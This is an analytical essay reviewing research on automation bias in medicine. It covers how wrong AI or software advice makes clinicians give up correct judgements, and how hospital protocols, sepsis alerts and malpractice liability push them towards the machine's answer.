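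In a planted-error experiment, the researchers decide beforehand which advice will be wrong. If they also randomly assign people to see right advice, wrong advice or none, any difference in the answers comes from the advice or from chance. Researchers can use the results to estimate how readily people give way, but not how often they do so in practice, which also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose clinicians are right in 80% of cases and give way half the time when wrong advice contradicts them. If the researchers plant wrong advice in 30 of every 100 cases, they will see about 12 harmful reversals. Software that was wrong in 3 of every 100 cases would produce about one.

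The share of people who abandon a correct judgement may also be different in a hospital. Someone who notices the software make several mistakes within an hour may start to distrust it. The share also depends on the kind of mistake, since more people will accept a plausible error than an absurd one.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues tested prescribing alerts on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student received a list of drugs to prescribe for each of nine invented patients. One drug on each list was dangerous for that patient and the rest were safe. For three patients, the software warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed that drug and falsely warned about a safe one. For the other three, the students knew the software wasn't checking anything. The table shows how often the students made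 each mistake.

| Mistake | No software check | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions on their own, so the software could help them considerably when it worked. When it failed, they did much worse than with no software. Nobody recorded a first judgement, so the experiment measures counterfactual harm but cannot identify individual reversals. Students without software caught the dangerous drug in 50.9% of scenarios, and students with faulty software caught it in 22.2%, so the faulty software prevented at least 56% of the catches that students would otherwise have made (28.7/50.9). By the same calculation, it prevented at least 61% of the right decisions about the safe drug. Lyell and colleagues caution that these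 results don't establish the rate in clinics, which will vary with the users, the tasks and the accuracy of the software.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI, which was deliberately wrong for 12 of them. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

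Both figures in each pair come from readers who had advice, so these falls don't measure lost skill, although people often quote them as if they did. A radiologist who would have misread a mammogram alone may read it correctly with correct advice and still misread it with wrong advice. That widens the gap between the two figures, even though the wrong advice didn't overturn a correct judgement.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues compared wrong advice with a baseline in an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to Michigan Engineering, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with the help of a model that read chest X-rays. Systematically biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points, while a standard model that also explained its predictions raised it by over four, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging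 bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

In June 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues began a randomised trial of advice from a language model, described in the protocol *Trust or Verify?*. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT on each. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower, even though the course had presumably taught everyone that such errors occur.

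About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the difference between the groups probably understates its effect on those who did consult it. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no unaided group, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises both this trial and the mammogram experiment, and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

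### Checking less, and checking without noticing

If automation bias works as formally defined, people with software will look for less evidence of their own. The students in the prescribing experiment could have caught every error. Each alert linked directly to an authoritative drug reference, and the students were instructed to check it every time because the alerts were occasionally wrong. A clinical pharmacist had rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal and five serious, so most were not borderline cases.

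Lyell and colleagues cite earlier laboratory research in which people who checked less accepted more wrong recommendations. They also cite experiments in which people opened all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong recommendation, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A log of the pages a doctor opened would therefore not reveal these cases.

The students' written reasons for overriding alerts support the same conclusion. Many who overrode a false alert had looked in the drug reference and found no such problem. Others wrote that the patient already took the drug or needed treatment for the condition. Students gave the same reasons for overriding correct alerts, so some evidently rejected false alerts for reasons that would have led them to reject correct ones too.

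Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, removed the need to look anything up. They asked 105 physicians to imagine treating an invented disease with an experimental drug. Each physician saw 60 patients in turn, half of whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

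The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 55.7% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51.0 for the others, though the right answer was 50 for both groups. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was zero. These physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 on average for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

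The physicians missed much of the evidence that the drug was useless because of their own treatment decisions. To discover that a drug is useless, a doctor has to see what happens to patients who don't get it. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Most of those who got the drug recovered, so it appeared to work. The same thing can happen in a real clinic when doctors treat everyone the software flags, because they never find out how those patients would have done without treatment.

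These physicians had no prior knowledge of the drug, so the classification did not overturn a correct judgement. The experiments do suggest that a doctor who has accepted a wrong classification may keep it despite contrary results from 60 patients. How much AI contributed is less clear, because no group saw the same classification from a laboratory test or a senior colleague. Vinas and colleagues note that most physicians learn to work within established classifications and not to challenge them without a strong reason. The participants probably also assumed that someone had validated this one.

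### Persuasive explanations

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased models in Jabbour's experiment, even though a flaw in an argument can be easier to spot than a wrong conclusion on its own. The explanations highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about nine points with these highlights and by over 11 points without them.

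Adding a written explanation to advice can increase both the good and the harm it does. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 prescribing questions each, for 3,855 decisions in all. The advice came from GPT-4o, with no planted errors. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the question bank used for the study, while the students scored 61.7% on a preliminary test. For each question, students divided 100 points among five drugs, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and then divided the points again. About half of the students also saw its reasoning. Accuracy here means the number of points on the right drug.

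When GPT-4o was right, explanations raised the students' average accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 points. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4. GPT-4o was right often enough for the overall effect to be a gain of 3.3 points. The averages look very different once the students' first answers are taken into account:

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Final accuracy, no explanation | Final accuracy, with explanation |
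|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Students who were right and received wrong advice without an explanation moved a long way, ending with only 35.7 points on the drug they had originally ranked first. With an explanation, they ended another 14 points lower. Students who were wrong and received right advice gained about 14 points from the explanation.

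The effect of an explanation depends on whether the student was already right. For students who were, an explanation adds 0.6 points when the machine is right and subtracts 14.4 when it is wrong, so they would benefit on average only if the machine were right more than 96% of the time. The threshold is about 9% for students who start out wrong and about 44% for all students together. In a clinic, nobody knows for certain whether their initial answer to a given question is right.

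Khanna and colleagues attribute the effect to fluency. They argue that a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer is right. The first claim is an assumption in their mathematical model, but an example from the experiment makes it believable. A 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack needs a drug for his blood fats. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30%, then discussed his cholesterol and triglyceride results and the merits of each drug. A student could check every result against the case notes, find no discrepancy, and still not know which drug should come first.

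To measure how heavily the students relied on the advice, the researchers calculated the accuracy that would justify each change in points. For example, a student who raises GPT-4o's choice from 30 points to 85 is treating GPT-4o as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, which does not follow from its own formula.) With explanations, students treated GPT-4o as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%.

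The paper describes anything above 73% as over-reliance. That seems harsh for the cases in which GPT-4o was right, since a good explanation can remind a student of half-forgotten pharmacology and give her a better reason to agree than GPT-4o's average accuracy. Comparing reliance on right and wrong advice is more informative. The gap was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them, so on this measure the students relied more on all the advice when it came with explanations, and were about as good as before at telling which of it to trust. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations made the students worse at this, because they increased the size of belief changes more after wrong advice than after right advice. But wrong advice will usually contradict more students than right advice does, so there is more room for their beliefs to change.

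Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities. The researchers had expected the probabilities to encourage caution, but explanations of wrong advice led to a loss of 6.6 points in the group that saw probabilities and 3.1 in the other. The difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance, although the researchers interpret it as evidence that showing uncertainty backfires. Among students who saw an explanation when GPT-4o was wrong, those who also saw probabilities kept more points on the right drug (11.6) than those who saw a single recommendation (7.3).

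Explanations may help less when readers know little. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones were not significantly better than no explanation. Format also matters. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with written explanations, heat maps, both or neither. Written explanations led to over-reliance, but combining them with heat maps was the most useful option, perhaps because the heat map gave readers something to check the text against. Explanations also did harm when their accuracy did not match the AI's, such as when the AI reached the right conclusion but the explanation was full of mistakes.

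Practising doctors did better than lay people in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing, while incorrect assistance did not mislead the clinicians. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* more cautiously describes the clinicians as "more resistant", and adds that they performed best when they saw only the prediction.

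That seems to contradict the experiment with GPT-4o, in which explanations helped on average. The students there were less accurate than the machine and often needed correcting. A primary care physician who can already recognise a rash benefits less from the machine's explanations and has more correct judgements to abandon. Explanations, like the citations that persuaded CORA's physicians, tend to move people towards the machine's answer, so whether they help depends on how often the machine is right when the person is wrong.

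### Low confidence

A doctor who is unsure ought to be easier to persuade, even by advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a student puts 60 points on the right drug and 10 on each of the other four. A machine that is right 73% of the time recommends one of the wrong drugs. If its errors fall evenly on the four wrong answers, it had a 6.75% chance of naming this drug by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies each starting belief by how well it predicts what the machine did:

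- the machine's choice: 0.10 × 0.73 = 0.0730
- her own choice: 0.60 × 0.0675 = 0.0405
- the other three drugs together: 0.30 × 0.0675 = 0.0203

Dividing by the total gives 55% for the machine's choice and 30% for hers. She should switch, and she will lose the right answer without reasoning badly. To keep it, she would have needed to start with more than 73 points on it. Some harmful reversals therefore result from following a sensible policy, and counting reversals in an experiment can't separate these from the ones caused by carelessness.

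It is less certain whether real clinicians behave this way. Khanna and colleagues grouped their students by ability, based on their first answers, and by confidence, based on how tightly they had concentrated their points. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations cut the accuracy of able but unsure students from 22.4 points to 10.0, and that of able and confident students from 18.4 to 12.5. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do most harm to competent people with a healthy amount of doubt.

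The figures only weakly support that. Without explanations, the able but unsure students kept more points on the right answer than the able and confident ones did, and we would expect the opposite if doubt made people give way. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and they found no statistically significant differences when they tested whether ability and confidence changed the effect of adding explanations to wrong advice. Less able students lost only three or four points, but they had so few on the right answer that they could hardly have lost many more.

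The evidence is firmer on how advice affects confidence afterwards. The researchers scored confidence from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (all points on one drug). When GPT-4o was wrong, students averaged 0.840 without explanations and 0.886 with them. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, confidence after misleading explanations did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Doubt often prompts a doctor to order another test or seek a second opinion, so a misled doctor who feels surer may be less likely to discover the mistake.

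### Inexperience

Dratsch's study of radiologists reading mammograms is usually cited as evidence that experience protects against wrong suggestions. Very experienced and inexperienced radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but still less than half the time. Dratsch told Medical Xpress (2023) that it was "surprising to find that even highly experienced radiologists were adversely impacted".

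The clinicians and lay people in the *Nature Medicine* study may have done different tasks, which would weaken the contrast between them as evidence for experience. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that 623 lay people sorted melanomas from ordinary moles, while 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students distinguished four other skin conditions, among them Lyme disease and eczema. If that is right, some of the difference between the groups could come from the conditions rather than the training. The physicians who trusted the meaningless drug classification had an average of 13 years' experience in the first experiment and nearly 11 in the second. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users.

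Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. According to Roy and colleagues, an older analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless findings, but that sensitivity fell by 14.5 points for the six who were best at it.

Those results can both be true, because the rate of reversals is how often a clinician would be right alone multiplied by how often she then gives way to wrong advice, and experience affects both. Suppose a trainee would be right alone in 50 out of 100 cases and gives way 60% of the time when wrong advice contradicts her. If the advice were wrong in all 100, she would lose 30 right answers. A specialist who would be right in 90 and gives way only 40% of the time would lose 36, because she had more right answers to lose. The specialist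 would still finish with 54 right answers and the trainee with 20, so a comparison of final accuracy would make experience look entirely protective.

### Time pressure

There is little evidence that hurried doctors check less. The closest test is in the prescribing experiment, where a third of the scenarios included an interruption. While the student was reading about a drug, a dose calculation appeared on the screen, and to answer it the student had to find and remember three pieces of information. With faulty alerts, interrupted students missed dangerous drugs almost exactly as often as uninterrupted students. The interrupted students accepted somewhat fewer false alerts, but the difference was not significant.

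These students were interrupted but not short of time, so they could take as long as they liked to find their place again. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the half-finished orders on the screen helped them do this. The researchers also tried to make the task harder by giving some patients longer histories and eight drugs instead of three. This did not increase the effect of wrong alerts either, but it barely affected how well the students caught dangerous drugs without software, so the cases were probably not hard enough to test whether difficulty matters.

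*Trust or Verify?* raises the possibility that decisions get worse as mental demands increase. But comparing its two groups cannot isolate the effect of workload, because they faced the same number of cases and differed only in the advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, which is a good reason to expect more harmful reversals on a busy night shift. To confirm this, researchers would need to give the same wrong advice to clinicians with different amounts of time.

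### A record of reliable advice

Software that is nearly always right gives its users little reason to keep checking it. Lyell and colleagues cite research on monitoring tasks in which more accurate automation led to more automation bias, so people were less able to notice failures. Dratsch expressed a similar worry about breast screening, which is repetitive and highly standardised.

Planted-error experiments might understate how readily clinicians give way, mainly because participants see the software fail so often. Lyell's students met faulty alerts in a third of their scenarios, and Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions for 30% of their mammograms. A radiologist who has agreed with the same program several thousand times has a far stronger reason to assume that it is right again, and an hour-long experiment can't reproduce that experience.

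There is a limit, though, to how much of the benefit of better software growing trust can cancel. CORA's physicians gave way 35.4% of the time when wrong advice contradicted their correct judgement. If they gave way every time, these harmful reversals would rise by a factor of 2.8. An improved CORA that contradicted correct physicians a fifth as often would therefore still cause fewer reversals, even if physicians always deferred to it. If it only halved these errors, complete deference would cause more harmful reversals than before.

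### Whether a colleague's wrong advice would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a human colleague misleads clinicians in the same way. If they are right, the term "automation bias" misidentifies the cause, and much of the research described here has only confirmed that advice influences people. Experiments in which participants are told that all the advice comes from a machine can't test this objection, because they include no advice presented as human for comparison.

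In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The participants were radiologists, who read such images for a living, and internal and emergency medicine doctors, who read them less often. According to *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an account of the same experiment, the researchers varied both the stated source of the advice and whether it was correct.

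Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it seemed to come from an AI. But according to Roy and colleagues' summary of the result, inaccurate advice significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy regardless of its labelled source. This supports the objection, because a radiologist could think less of an AI's advice and still be misled by it as much as by a colleague's.

The experiment tests only the label, though. Humans wrote all the advice, so it can't show whether a language model's own prose persuades people more than a colleague's would. Khanna and colleagues think it does, and cite research suggesting that people hesitate and hedge when unsure, which gives listeners a clue that a language model's fluent explanation lacks. Roy and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate, so a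 colleague who is occasionally wrong might keep a doctor's trust longer than a program with an identical record.

Researchers also disagree about what the term describes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a cognitive heuristic account, in which people use advice as a mental shortcut, and an overtrust account, in which they trust the system more than it deserves. If the overtrust account is right, people who trust a system most should follow it most. Vinas and colleagues expected this, but neither the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability nor their general attitudes to AI significantly predicted how much they followed its classification. This is modest evidence against the overtrust account, because the effect of a positive attitude was fairly close to significance (p = 0.073) and the physicians gave their ratings only after they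 had finished treating patients. The results from Gaube's radiologists add to it, since their low opinion of the AI's advice did not protect them.

Jovchevski and colleagues see such deference as a moral problem because it interferes with clinicians' autonomy and their duty to exercise judgement. That concern would apply even when the machine is right. It also seems to apply to a junior doctor who defers to a consultant, although hospitals generally expect some deference of that kind.

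The word "bias" also suggests that clinicians follow machines too much overall, which is a separate claim from saying that bad advice sometimes misleads them. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, argue that rejecting good advice does more harm than following bad advice. The CORA figures fit that view, since physicians gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice but rejected 61 corrections. Lyell's students also overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts and prescribed drugs that could have seriously harmed the patient.

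## Protocols and liability that favour the machine's answer

A clinician who correctly thinks the machine is wrong may still do what it recommends. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2023, describes the case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert warned her that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the alarm was false and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia, which can cause some of the same abnormal results. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol whenever the system flagged a patient for sepsis. She needed a physician's approval to override it, and she could face disciplinary action if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and extra cost, and the test was negative.

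UC Davis described the rules differently. It told the newspaper that it recommends steps such as the blood draw but does not require them, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician. It said that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts could be honest, since staff may believe a rule is stricter than the written policy. Even on the hospital's version, drawing the blood is easier than refusing, because a nurse who refuses has to call a doctor and defend her view, knowing that if she is wrong the patient could die and others will know that she ignored a warning.

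### What a sepsis protocol gains

Beebe was right about the diagnosis, as far as one negative test can show, but the blood draw may still have been justified. Doctors often test for conditions that a patient probably doesn't have. Suppose that failing to test a patient who has sepsis is 50 times as bad as drawing blood from one who doesn't. Drawing blood is then worthwhile whenever the chance of sepsis is above 1 in 51, or about 2%, so even a nurse who is 95% sure of a false alarm should do it. The protocol overrode Beebe's judgement that the patient did not need the test, and the negative result doesn't show whether that judgement was right.

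False alarms are also so common that being right about one proves little. UC San Diego Health's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care* reports that Gabriel Wardi, who directs sepsis care there, had tried for years to build alerts from electronic records, and that the early ones were wrong almost all the time. If 5 alerts in 100 were genuine, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 95 times but would leave five patients with sepsis untested. On the 50-to-1 scale, those five omissions count as 250 units, while testing all 100 patients counts as 95. A strict rule to test every patient flagged is therefore better than dismissing every alert. But a nurse who could pick out 60 of the false alarms without missing a real case would do better than the rule, with a total of 35. A hospital can find out whether its nurses are that good only if it records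 their opinions before the results come back.

The balance of risks changes when the protocol calls for treatment instead of a test. After a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a nurse reportedly objected that giving the patient fluids could cause a dangerous overload (AI Incident Database, 2026). The objection prevailed because a physician with the authority to change the order was there, took it seriously, and ordered a different treatment.

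Better alerts would reduce the conflict. According to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), the model UC San Diego now uses tracks more than 150 variables and sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence. In principle, that addresses Beebe's objection about leukaemia.

Hospitals may also be able to get much of the benefit of early warnings without requiring anyone to obey them. CONCERN, a model developed at Columbia University, calculates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on the patient and from notes such as "seems off". At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a raised score prompts nurses to work out what is wrong. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* describes a randomised trial across 74 clinical units that found fewer deaths and less sepsis. The trial supports the warnings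 but doesn't show whether requiring a response would add anything. To find out, a hospital would have to give the same alerts to two groups of wards and require a response in only one.

### How many nurses cannot override

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Becker's reports that 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% that they were not allowed to, and 34% that they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. About one in six of the nurses surveyed (65% of 24%) had therefore received advice they thought was bad and could not reject on their own authority.

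The survey measures what nurses believed, and nobody checked who was right. Some were surely mistaken, and some of the conflicts were about staffing rather than a patient's treatment. The union, National Nurses United, also has a position to defend. It called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care when it published a larger survey in 2024, and it was still campaigning two years later, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*.

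More than 2,300 nurses and union members answered the 2024 survey (Advisory Board, 2024). Half said their employers used algorithms to score how sick patients were and how much nursing they needed, and 69% of that half said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The scores depend on nurses charting in real time, so a patient's score may be out of date if they have deteriorated since the last entry. That is a good reason to think the nurses were sometimes right, but the 69% doesn't show how often they disagreed with the scores, and two nurses assessing the same patient might also disagree.

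The American Nurses Association's 2026 report on AI states that nurses "remain the final accountable decision-makers" (Pennic, 2026, *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*). This principle is uncomfortable for a nurse who needs permission to disagree, because she answers for a decision she could not make alone. Clinicians quoted by Becker's expect nurses penalised for overriding an algorithm to rely on it more. If so, nurses who at first complied under protest may eventually stop forming their own opinions.

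### Blame for following and for rejecting advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell short of reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A doctor can be liable for negligently using a flawed recommendation. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) adds that she may become liable for ignoring AI once its use is part of standard care, which would put her under pressure to defer to it.

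Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI about a patient with chest pain, as her guideline requires. She believes the AI is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% chance of one condition, which fits the symptoms, so she treats the patient for it. The patient actually has a much rarer condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. Under the usual principles, she is negligent if an emergency specialist would have got it right, although her department told her to use and trust the system. Holm and colleagues compare overruling the AI to overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

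Potential jurors seem to be more forgiving. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which US adults judged the case of a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

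*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than lay people's. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received.

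| Treatment given | What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed wrong advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected right advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed wrong advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected right advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

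(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

The US adults in 2020 rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the treatment she gave, whether or not that treatment was standard. They rated her 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected standard advice was rated lowest because she lost both advantages. When a clinician correctly sees that her patient is an exception, jurors will probably find her reasonable if she follows the standard advice and it harms the patient, but they will judge her more harshly than any of the other doctors if she departs from it and harm follows.

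Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a replication, and the four ratings do fall in the same order. But the machine's agreement raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020. The wording of the question and the recruitment of participants also changed, so the smaller effect may not mean that Americans have become less impressed by AI. Among the German physicians, agreement raised ratings by 0.76 points when the doctor gave the non-standard dose but only 0.24 when she gave the standard one, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

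### Missed findings on a scan

These experiments always included an AI, so they can't show whether jurors reward doctors for agreeing with it or punish them for disagreeing. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues added a comparison without AI in a 2025 experiment (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

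| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Making the same mistake as the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist compared with having no AI, since the differences of 6.3 and 1.7 points could be due to chance. Disagreeing with the AI when it was right counted against the radiologist by 16.6 points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. In these cases, jurors punished disagreement more than they rewarded agreement. Telling them about false alarms removed the penalty for the brain bleed but less than half of it for the cancer.

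The radiologist's procedure matters too. In a 2026 experiment in *Nature Health*, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people another case about a missed brain bleed, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). A 50-year-old patient arrives with signs of a stroke. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, the radiologist reports no bleed, and a drug given for the stroke makes the bleeding worse, causing irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found a breach of duty. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the extra reading protected only the radiologist. (Whether reading twice protects patients is a separate question about safeguards.)

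The AI was right in both versions, so this experiment covers only radiologists who should have followed it. Bernstein said in a 2026 interview with AJMC that his team's work had also shown mistaken AI leading radiologists into errors when they had been correct without it. Nobody knows how jurors would treat a radiologist misled in this way after two readings. The "AI also missed it" condition from 2025 comes closest, but that radiologist may never have seen the bleed. If a radiologist recorded a bleed at the first reading and deleted it after the AI cleared the scan, the record would prove that she was right at first, and the two-stage procedure might then hurt her defence.

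### When the legal risk favours giving way

Blame is only half of a doctor's legal risk, because a patient who comes to no harm has nothing to sue over. A doctor who correctly rejects bad advice will normally never meet a jury. Tobia and colleagues make this point themselves, and some simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose jurors would find against 50% of doctors who followed wrong advice and 75% of those who rejected right advice, and that both mistakes are equally likely to injure the patient and lead to a trial. If the doctor thinks that the machine has a chance *q* of being right, her risk of losing a case is:

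- if she follows the advice: (1 − *q*) × 50%
- if she rejects it: *q* × 75%

The two risks are equal when *q* is 40%. A doctor who is 55% sure of her own answer would therefore be legally safer following the machine, though her patient would be better off if she didn't. On these figures, liability gives her a reason to abandon her answer even when it is right. A doctor who is 90% sure would face a risk of 45% if she followed the advice and 7.5% if she rejected it, so she would have a strong legal reason to keep her own answer.

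Liability also pushes doctors towards some errors more than others. In the radiology experiments, the penalty fell on doctors who dismissed a flag, and no experiment tested a doctor who accepted a false one. A radiologist worried about lawsuits may therefore abandon a correct "nothing there" more readily than a correct "there is a bleed". That would mean more needless biopsies for suspected cancer. In a suspected stroke, a false report of bleeding could deprive the patient of a drug that would have helped.

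Doctors may fear lawsuits more than their actual risk of being sued warrants. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a psychiatrist asked of AI-supported recommendations, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026), 38% of the junior doctors surveyed said the clinician alone would be responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and none said the developer alone. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them. None of this evidence measures how often fear of a lawsuit has changed a diagnosis.

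Some legal scholars expect the opposite effect. They argue in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that the safest way for doctors to use AI is to confirm decisions they have already made, because the law protects doctors who keep to standard care. A doctor who did that would change few correct decisions to wrong ones, but she would also lose the chance to have her mistakes corrected, and a false confirmation would reassure her. The ratings from Tobia and colleagues only partly support this advice, since participants rated doctors who accepted non-standard advice slightly more favourably than those who rejected it.

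### Blame for hospitals

Hospitals face different incentives from the doctors they employ. In two studies published in 2026, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues examined how people react when medical care injures a patient. According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when the care involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. They reacted less strongly when the physician appeared to have worked actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

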